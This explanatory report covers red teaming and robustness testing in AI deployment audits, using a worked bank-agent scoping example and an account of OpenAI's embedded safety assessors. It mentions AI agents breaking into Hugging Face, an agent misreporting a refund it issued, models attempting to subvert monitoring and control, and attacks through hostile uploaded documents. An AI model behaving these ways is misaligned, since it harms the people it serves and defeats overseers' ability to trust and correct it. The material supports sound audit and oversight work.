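# Red teaming and robustness testing in AI deployment audits

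## What an AI deployment audit is and what testing adds to it

An AI deployment audit is a structured judgement on whether the evidence supports stated claims about a system that is about to go into use. The system may be an ordinary one, such as a program that sorts photographs or scores loan applications, or a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers and auditors gather much of the evidence by testing the system. They attack it, disturb its inputs and run it in simulations. The people responsible for the release then decide whether to deploy the system, restrict it or hold it back.

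A test records the outputs a system gave to particular inputs under particular conditions. An audit goes further, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), because auditors must judge whether the collected evidence is adequate for the claim and state the scope and limits of that judgement. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 percent of the ratings expressed agreement, but nobody has yet measured how well the requirements work in a real audit.

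### From a claim to a conclusion

Owotogbe and colleagues use the example of an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category. Suppose a developer wants to sell a classifier for use with cheap cameras, whose pictures are full of random speckle. Auditors need a claim, which is an explicit statement that a named system will behave acceptably under stated conditions. The developer might claim that version 2.1 of the classifier will label at least 90 percent of pictures correctly when they carry Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel, drawn from a bell curve) of a stated strength. "It copes well with noise" would be too vague to check. The 90 percent is the acceptance criterion, the result that a test must reach for the claim to count as supported. It must be fixed in advance, because a developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the score can always choose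 one that the system passes.

The testers take 1,000 labelled pictures, add the noise and count the correct answers. Suppose they count 915, or 91.5 percent. This observation meets the 90 percent criterion. But a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level, so the true accuracy could be slightly below 90 percent. Whether the claim passes depends on whether the criterion applies to the measured score or to the bottom of that range, which should have been stated in the claim beforehand. The auditor also needs to know whether the 1,000 pictures resemble those that customers will take, whether any of them leaked into the training data, and whether the developer tested the version it means to sell. Evidence on these points comes from logs, documentation and development records rather than from the test score.

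If the checks succeed, the auditor can conclude that the evidence supports the claim for version 2.1, for that noise at that strength, and for pictures like those in the sample. Blur, fog and poor lighting need separate tests, because a model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. The conclusion about the model, which is the trained component, also may not hold for the whole product, because other software might crop or compress the pictures before the model receives them.

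The result will also age, because a new version of the model or a change in the cameras can make it unrepresentative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says this can happen within days or weeks for frontier systems. It proposes that every finding come with a list of its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

### Kinds of test

The noise trial is an example of robustness testing, which checks whether behaviour stays acceptable when inputs or operating conditions change in defined ways. Non-adversarial robustness testing covers changes that arise naturally, such as noise, a worn sensor or customers who differ from the people in the training data. In adversarial robustness testing, someone makes the changes to cause a failure. The two can give very different results for the same classifier, because an attacker searches for the model's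 weakest point, which random noise seldom hits. The 91.5 percent therefore can't be used to estimate accuracy under attack.

An adversarial test needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources. Someone who can only submit pictures through a website is a weaker attacker than someone who has a copy of the classifier to study. A defence that stops the first may do nothing against the second, so a test result is almost meaningless without its threat model.

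Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as attackers or difficult users. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, divides an exercise into four steps: assembling a team and setting objectives, devising and running attacks, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings. Ofcom contrasts this with benchmark tests, which give every model the same predetermined prompts. Because each red-team exercise is tailored, its results mostly can't be compared between models as benchmark scores can, but the testers can follow up a weakness as soon as they notice it.

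Simulation testing runs the system in an imitation of its future use. In a replay simulation, testers give a new model the openings of past real conversations to see how it would have answered. In a scenario simulation, they place the model in an artificial environment built to resemble a real task or setting. For an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), this might be a mock company with email and files.

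Practitioners do not use these labels consistently. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations run red teams, the boundaries between red teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation have become increasingly blurred. When a developer reports that it has red-teamed or audited a model, readers can tell little from the word alone about what the testers did.

### Where red teaming comes from

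*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy. By its account, the Prussian army adopted the game in 1812. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s, the US Navy started a programme to find weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. The programme was still running when the Defense Science Board reviewed it in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). Computer security had its own version of red teaming by 1974. The US Air Force wanted to handle secret and top secret material together on Multics, a time-sharing operating system, and two of its officers led an attempt to break in. *Multics Security Evaluation*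 (Karger and Schell, 1974) reported weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. It concluded that Multics was unfit for open use at several levels of secrecy but acceptable in a "benign" setting with restricted access, a conclusion that resembles a modern deployment decision. It also warned that a "tiger team", its term for such a group of expert attackers, can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none.

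The National Security Agency had red teams testing classified systems in the 1980s, as Majumdar and colleagues recount, and the practice spread widely in AI after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest public exercise to date. President Biden brought the term into federal policy on 30 October 2023 with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* pointed out that this definition was broader than the one security specialists usually use, because it did not require testers to act as attackers. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to produce guidelines and directed the Commerce Department to require developers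 of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the AGORA policy database's entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, marks it as defunct. A White House order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing of models within 30 days of public release, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

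### What each kind of test can settle

People use tests to answer three questions: whether a system can fail in a given way, how often it will fail in use, and whether its safeguards hold against a determined attacker. A test that answers one of these questions well may be almost no help with the others.

Red teaming is the natural method for finding out whether a system can fail in a given way. One confirmed failure proves that it can. If the search finds nothing, the system might still fail that way, for the reason Karger and Schell gave, and how reassuring the result is depends on the searchers' skill and how long they searched. Formal verification is a mathematical check that a property holds for every input within a defined region. It can rule out a failure inside that region, but nobody can define a region that covers everything a user might type into a chatbot.

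To estimate how often a system will fail in use, testers need to use inputs that resemble real use and count failures out of a known total. Red teamers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so the share that causes a failure is a poor estimate of the failure rate for ordinary users. Non-adversarial robustness tests measure the failure rate under a stated condition. Replay simulation comes closer to the real mix of requests because real users wrote the openings. Scenario simulation can estimate failure rates for tasks with no past records, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on how closely the artificial setting resembles the real one.

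Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one out of every 100,000 conversations. A capable red team might produce an example in an afternoon, while a representative sample of 1,000 conversations would very probably contain none. Both results would be correct. If the chatbot had ten million conversations a day, it would still give such advice about a hundred times a day.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to keep a model's abilities from causing harm. Ordinary use rarely tests them, so a low failure rate among ordinary users is weak evidence that they work. An audit should test them adversarially, using a written threat model and testers who have the time, skill and information that the threat model assumes an attacker has. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 500 attempts has a better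 than 99 percent chance of getting through at least once. This is one reason to report the counting rules with any attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of attack goals that succeed.

### What auditors can see

The auditor's access limits how far any of these tests can go. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following forms of access.

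| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Test sets, manual attacks, automated attacks that need only outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | The model's weights (its learned parameters), its intermediate computations, and the ability to train it further | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, a search for dormant abilities |
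| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Scrutiny of data and methods, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is a different kind of access from the others, and an auditor can have it without seeing the model's weights, or see the weights without having it. For the noisy pictures, black-box access is enough to measure accuracy, but only outside-the-box access would show whether the test pictures were in the training data. When a chatbot refuses a request, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. This matters if the developer later removes the filter, or if someone steals the model without it.

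Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works whatever the internal design, and makes repeated queries easy. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, which is too strong, because that holds only for the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the public gets the same version. But calling black-box access a minimum does not mean it is sufficient, so the two papers' positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Black-box access may be adequate for estimating a failure rate under stated conditions, but it is a poor basis for claiming that safeguards would survive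 an attacker who has stolen the weights.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves. At the start of 2024, Casper and colleagues found that developers mainly evaluated unreleased and proprietary systems in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively. Developers know their systems best and can test them earliest, but they also have a commercial interest in releasing them.

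Many bring in specialists, because attacking a model well takes knowledge of the subject as well as of the model. A chemist can recognise a dangerous answer that a software engineer would miss. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employee red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, legal, historical or ethical matters. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that established cybersecurity red teams add AI expertise, since attackers will exploit both the model and the surrounding software. Government institutes also test models. Ofcom noted that by 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was testing models' abilities and the strength of companies' safeguards.

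The case for the remaining group, independent auditors, rests on companies' conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given the record of other industries, and that publication alone cannot replace an auditor because many relevant details should stay confidential. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information and the power to set their own evaluation criteria, and they define four assurance levels to grade how much confidence an audit deserves. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the proposal. It still deserves to be taken seriously because, as they describe current practice, access usually depends on private contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments.

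Too much independence can make a red team ineffective. The Defense Science Board found that military red teams fail when the organisation they are supposed to challenge captures them, and also when they are so far removed from decisions that nobody listens. The red team in the Navy's submarine programme avoided both problems for three decades. Its members had access to submarine details and were free to criticise, and they answered to a senior official outside the programme's management who could order changes.

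## How an audit sets the scope of testing

A test can only support conclusions about what it covered, so auditors decide what to cover before they start. They record these decisions in a scope statement, which readers can use to check the audit's conclusions.

A hypothetical bank wants to put a customer-service agent into its mobile app. The agent has four tools, which let it read the logged-in customer's accounts, issue refunds, read receipts and letters that the customer uploads, and pass a conversation to staff. The bank bought the underlying language model from an outside developer, then wrote the model's instructions, connected the tools and added a filter that checks every outgoing message. The bank's payment software rejects any refund above £200 unless a person has approved it. The bank hires an auditor to find out whether the agent is fit to launch.

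### The scoping choices in order

The bank begins with the claim that its agent is "safe and reliable". No test could support or refute that, so the auditor asks what would make the bank regret the launch. The managers name paying refunds that the bank does not owe and showing one customer's data to another. These need separate claims, because the bank can tolerate a few wrong refunds but not a single disclosure. The auditor adds a claim that the agent will grant the refunds that customers are due, because otherwise an agent that refused every refund could pass the audit. Owotogbe and colleagues list such trade-offs as a known difficulty of robustness auditing, since making a system more robust can also make it less accurate, less fair or harder to use.

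The auditor next sets the system boundary, which separates what the audit examines from what it takes as given. The narrowest boundary would contain only the language model. A wider one adds the instructions, the tools, the filter and the payment software. The widest also includes the organisation: the staff who take over difficult conversations, the managers who can rewrite the instructions, and whoever reads the alerts. A wide boundary takes more work to test and makes it harder to tell which part caused a failure. But the bank's claims are about money and data leaving the bank, so the auditor includes everything that can release or stop them.

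The threat model names the attackers. A customer might want a refund for something she never bought. A fraudster with no account at the bank might send a customer a false invoice, knowing that she will upload it. A thief might have a customer's unlocked phone, and a dishonest employee might edit the agent's instructions. Each has different knowledge and opportunities, and the auditor has to say which of them the testers will imitate and how much effort the testers will spend.

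A threat model covers only the failures that somebody causes on purpose. The list of failure modes, the ways a claim could turn out false, must also include accidents. The agent might issue a refund twice because the payment system was slow to confirm the first one, send the right amount to the wrong account, or tell a customer that her refund is on its way and never issue it. The bank's complaint records and refund staff are good sources for this list, because people already make many of these mistakes.

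The auditor should list everything the tests leave out. Readers tend to assume that an audit covered anything it does not mention, so an unlisted exclusion makes the conclusion look broader than it is. The bank's auditor excludes stolen phones because the bank's fraud team already tests the app's login. Languages other than English are a harder case. If customers can write to the agent in Polish, excluding Polish from the tests doesn't remove the risk, and the bank should either block Polish at launch or accept that it has no evidence about that risk.

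Besides sending messages and reading replies, the testers must be able to see a log of what each tool did, because an agent can write "I have not issued a refund" and issue one anyway. They also need a full copy of the system with invented accounts, so that their attacks don't put real customers' money at risk.

The time available limits how thorough every part of an audit can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse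 than that of human researchers. Auditors under such pressure can still report the problems they find, but they have much less basis for ruling out others.

The acceptance criterion should depend on how much harm the bank is prepared to bear. Suppose the bank expects 40,000 refund requests a month and the agent wrongly pays 0.5 percent of them. With a limit of £200 per refund, those 200 errors would lose the bank at most £40,000 a month, which it decides it can afford. The harm from disclosing personal data can't be calculated this way, so the criterion there is zero disclosures in a stated amount of testing. Disclosures may still happen in use, but the criterion gives the bank a clear rule for when to stop the launch.

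Finally, the auditor lists the changes after which the audit's conclusion will no longer hold. The bank controls some of these, such as adding a tool or raising the refund limit, but the outside developer might also update the model without asking the bank. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly (such as governance and safety culture), a fresh review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that can change at any time. The bank's automated monitoring could check daily that the live system's version numbers and settings match those in the audit.

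### The bank's scope statement

| Choice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Release 3.2 of the agent pays refunds only where the bank's policy allows them, grants refunds that are due, and shows customers only their own data, within the limits under "acceptance criterion" |
| System boundary | The language model, the bank's instructions, the four tools, the message filter, the payment software's £200 limit, and the staff who take over conversations |
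| Threat model | Customers using their own accounts, and outsiders who get a customer to upload a document. They know how the app behaves but have not seen its instructions or code. They spend up to five hours on each goal |
| Failure modes | Undeserved, duplicate or misdirected refunds; promised refunds that never arrive; refusal of refunds that are due; disclosure of another customer's data |
| Exclusions | Stolen phones and passwords, dishonest employees, voice calls, and languages other than English, which the bank will block at launch |
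| Access | A full copy of the system with invented accounts, logs of every tool's actions, the instructions and filter settings (for the auditor but not for the testers who play attackers), and interviews with refund staff |
| Time | Six weeks, including up to 300 hours of attacks |
| Acceptance criterion | In ordinary use, wrong payments on at most 0.5 percent of refund requests and wrong refusals on at most 3 percent, both at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range. Under attack, success on at most 2 of 40 refund goals and on none of 20 data goals. Half the goals of each type use uploaded documents |
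| Expiry | Any change to the model, instructions, tools, filter or refund limit; the launch of voice calls or another language; otherwise six months |

An attack goal is one specific result, such as a £150 refund for a purchase that never happened. Setting the goals before testing stops the testers from counting twenty variations on one successful attack as twenty successes, and the bank from later dismissing a success as something nobody would want to do.

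### What a narrower test would have shown

Suppose the bank proposes to save time by testing the language model without its tools. The testers give the model the bank's instructions and 1,000 written requests for refunds that the policy forbids. The model agrees to 20 of them, or 2 percent.

The 2 percent figure might overstate the real agent's rate of wrong payments, because the payment software would have blocked some of the 20 refunds. It might also understate that rate, because a model without tools cannot pay the same refund twice, misread an account or send money to the wrong person, so the test counts those failures as zero. Nobody knows the size of either error, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The test supports only the claim that the model, with these instructions, turns down 98 percent of such requests in writing. That is useful for rewriting the instructions,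 but it is almost no help in deciding whether to give the model access to the bank's money.

Or suppose the bank allows a test of the whole system but asks the auditor to leave out hostile documents, arguing that most uploads are honest receipts. This removes 20 of the 40 refund goals. The testers achieve 1 of the remaining 20 with typed messages, a success rate of 5 percent, which is the most the acceptance criterion allows. If the test had included hostile documents and the testers had achieved 8 of those 20 goals, they would have had 9 successes out of 40, far above the limit of 2.

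Even the combined rate of 22.5 percent would understate the problem, because it is an average over two routes and attackers have no reason to divide their efforts evenly between them. Once they learn that documents work better, the relevant figure is 40 percent. Leaving out documents also excludes innocent customers who upload a fraudster's invoice and may find that the agent has acted against them, unlike customers who type dishonest requests to cheat the bank. With the narrower test, the auditor could support a launch only if the upload tool stays switched off.

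### The abstraction error

Relying on the model-only test can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from judging the whole of something by a part or a simplified version of it. They are mainly concerned with AI companies rather than banks. They think risk emerges from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact, so even rigorous tests of a model or a product cannot settle every claim about safety and security. For example, a company might leave an excellent model's weights on a poorly protected server, or a manager under commercial pressure might switch off a safeguard that works well.

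For this reason they want auditors to look at the company as a whole and at four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of or tampering with information, and wider social effects such as addiction. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, because these can cause harm without reaching a customer, and an audit that starts with a product launch would miss them.

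METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a wider scope than a single-model audit because METR assessed each participating company rather than each model. The companies provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of waiting for a public release. The companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public version, which limited what outsiders could check.

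Narrow tests are still useful alongside a company-wide audit. If the bank's agent pays a wrong refund, its engineers need to know whether the model, the refund tool or a member of staff was at fault, and testing each part separately is often the quickest way to find out. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part. An auditor can avoid this by widening the test or limiting the conclusion to what was tested.

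### How well supported the list of choices is

Most of the choices in the bank's statement also appear, in some form, in the work of Owotogbe and colleagues, the most systematic attempt so far to establish what a robustness audit should contain. It draws on the 74 studies, out of 2,890 records, that met the criteria for relevance and quality. In the survey, 128 practitioners each rated all 43 requirements, and 81.2 percent of the ratings were favourable. Owotogbe and colleagues classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported.

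The practitioners also wrote 586 substantive comments. Most refined the wording, the boundaries or the conditions for access and evidence, but the comments also led to a forty-fourth requirement, on external components and supply chains. The bank's dependence on another company's model illustrates why practitioners would want it. Nobody has rated this requirement, because it came out of the survey.

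Agreement in a survey is weak evidence that the requirements work. The practitioners rated how relevant and applicable each requirement seemed, one at a time, so they never had to choose between them. An auditor with six weeks does have to choose, and the survey doesn't show which requirements would find the most faults. A better test would be to plant known flaws in several systems, give some audit teams the requirements while others use only their usual methods, and count the flaws each team finds. Until someone runs such a trial, the list is best used to check for omissions. It can remind an auditor to ask about suppliers, but an audit might satisfy every item and still be bad.

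### Assurance levels

Two auditors could use the bank's scope statement and obtain the same scores but deserve different degrees of trust, for example if one checked that the test copy matched the live system and the other accepted the bank's assurance that it did. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe this difference. They grade the audit rather than the system, so a system can do badly in a high-level audit.

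| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and speak mainly about the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as the starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and take a more complete view of company-level risks | Proposed as the next step for the most advanced developers |
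| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |
| AAL-4 | Do all this and also rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |

An honest, careful bank should get much the same results at every level. The levels matter when a company is dishonest or mistaken about its own system. At AAL-1, a bank that supplied a specially prepared copy of its agent might well go undetected. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to prove that no such substitution had taken place. Proving this for a frontier company, with thousands of computers and many versions of each model, would take methods that do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots to develop them.

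They suggest ways to give auditors more access in the meantime without exposing secrets. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors, who would then have to trust the summary.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

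OpenAI has worked with outside testers since GPT-4. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the earlier arrangement as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to reach a claim about a particular ability. For GPT-5, the subjects tested included cyberattacks, deception and the planning of laboratory work. On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, chief executive Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, matching a promise by its rival Anthropic. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for external testing, including time for the company to address findings before they are published.

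On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. An embedded assessor works inside the company for a period instead of testing its models from outside.

Apollo Research is to spend four months there with a team of six, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its subject is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned with the developer's intentions and under control. The newsletter thezvi reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess:

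- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims complement one another. A clean record of internal use means little if nobody could have noticed an attempt at subversion, so Apollo also has to examine detectability. Tests that find no subversion are more convincing if the training gave the model no reason to learn it. The claims don't specify which models and dates they cover. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the agreement ties Apollo's access to specific models and periods. The claims also don't specify how often a monitor must catch the reasoning for it to count as detectable, and whoever sets that threshold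 will largely decide whether the detectability claim passes.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader study of monitoring but have not settled its scope. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a specialist contractor's than an auditor's.

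#### Access, redaction and publication

The terms differ between assessors. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk, or if it is OpenAI's intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's two public reports, but OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

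Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, together with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models, a subject that Brundage and colleagues particularly wanted audits to cover. The OpenAI Foundation's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full text, so outsiders will have to rely on the committee to act on anything Transluce finds about those models.

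#### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Her practical objection was that employees tell investigators about things the investigators have failed to ask about. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage the people with the most awkward things to report.

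Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made a similar complaint. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, and they said that the structure made it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. They have a personal dispute with the company, but they also know first-hand what an employee can see. The newsletter itself objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If that is right, the pilots leave the organisation itself out of scope, and a favourable set of reports could encourage the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe.

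OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway through training. The company told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, though the assessments could meet that agreement and still fall short of what Altman promised.

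The critics are right on the narrower factual question. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and has an incentive not to criticize it, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The assessors will still see training records and internal tests that outsiders have rarely seen. This arrangement resembles Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2 in its use of non-public information and their AAL-1 in its dependence on what the company chooses to supply.

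The scope may have shrunk further since. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, Apollo could at best support its claim about training for that part, and could say little about internal use.

### Payment and independence

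The bank in the example pays its auditor, as companies under audit usually do. An auditor who blocks the launch may not get next year's contract, and a reputation for leniency may bring in many contracts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on forms of payment that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They would also have a supervisory body oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

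Transluce avoids the most obvious problem by accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace for the pilot. Somebody else must therefore pay the staff, which is manageable for a six-week pilot at one company but would be hard to extend to every developer. Goodfire's position is more complicated. According to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. This does not necessarily bias Goodfire in OpenAI's favour, but readers of an assessment by Goodfire would want to know about it.

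OpenAI pays no fee but can still influence the assessment, because it approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on site, decides on requests for further access and reviews the report before release. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. The objection is sound on access, because an assessor who can't choose the evidence can't rule out that the company withheld the worst of it.

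The objection is weaker when applied to all control by the company. Any developer would need to screen people who will handle unreleased models, and publishing an unrepaired weakness is dangerous. Assessors who also work with rival companies cannot expect to share trade secrets between them. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public versions of audit reports and think companies should have a chance to correct factual errors, but they do not accept undue influence on the conclusions.

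That line is hardest to hold when the auditor and the company disagree. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation. Nobody outside OpenAI can order the company to hand over a document, so Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The bank's auditor could easily put the same promise in its contract, along with a fee that the bank must pay whatever the result.

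## Searching for failures with red teams

Once the bank has signed the scope statement, its testers can start on the 60 attack goals. A successful attack proves that the agent can fail, but if none succeeds, the value of the result depends on how good the search was.

### The steps of an exercise

The organiser chooses testers to suit the failures it wants to find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour when it tested GPT-4. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and biased portrayals mattered more, so OpenAI needed different testers. The bank would want at least one tester who has investigated refund fraud. The work can also harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read whatever output they provoke.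 Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

The organiser then gives the testers a particular version of the system. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what the model can do, but not how safe the finished product will be. Only the released product has every protection, including the monitoring of live accounts, and by then customers are already using it. The bank's auditor has a full copy of release 3.2, which is close to the released product. The bank's engineers must not change that copy during the test, or findings from the first week may not apply to the agent they launch.

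Testers looking for unknown risks usually get open-ended instructions, while those checking known risks may get set subjects and a type of attacker to imitate. The bank's testers might spend two days using the agent as ordinary customers would, following up anything odd, before turning to the 60 goals. The interface affects what they try. A direct software connection lets them send thousands of messages automatically, while the app shows them what a customer would see.

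For each finding, OpenAI asks its testers to record the conversation, the type of problem, a risk level and the reasons for that level. Testers of an agent should also include the log of what each tool did. Some platforms record findings automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one that saves each finding with the attack, the system's reply, a link to the full exchange, and a score from 0 to 1 for how far the system complied. The platform combines this score with the category of the attacker's goal to grade severity from "info" to "critical". This helps sort hundreds of findings, but a wrongly paid £5 refund would get the same grade as a £200 one unless someone had put them in separate categories. People who know the bank's business should therefore review the grades, considering how much a failure would cost, how many people could cause it and whether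 the bank could reverse it.

Someone other than the finder then tries to reproduce the failure. A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time. If a second tester repeats an attack 20 times and it works 3 times, the bank knows that the failure is real and roughly how often to expect it. If the attack never works again, the first success may have come from a fault in the test copy. But if the logs show that the agent really disclosed another customer's data, the bank shouldn't dismiss the finding just because nobody can repeat it.

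After the engineers have made a fix, the testers repeat the attack. If it fails 20 times in a row, that is good evidence of improvement, though not proof, since an attack that still had a 15 percent chance of success would fail 20 times in a row about 4 percent of the time. The testers should also try new variations, because the engineers may have blocked only the wording they saw, and send some honest requests to check that the agent still grants refunds that are due. Under the bank's scope statement, earlier results are no longer valid after any change to the agent's instructions or filter, so the bank has to attempt all 60 goals again, not just the failed ones.

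All this takes time, which many teams don't have. The red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* often did their work after the product was finished and just before its release, when a serious finding is hardest to act on.

### From a finding to a repeatable test

A red-team finding starts as an anecdote about one conversation with one version of a model. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns some of these findings into tests that it can run on every later version.

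When a red team reports a behaviour, the company first decides whether it is wrong. Some findings clearly break an existing policy. If no policy covers the finding, the company must write one or change how it wants the model to behave. For example, when testers talked to GPT-4o, the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its answers. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, then built an evaluation to detect when it used any other.

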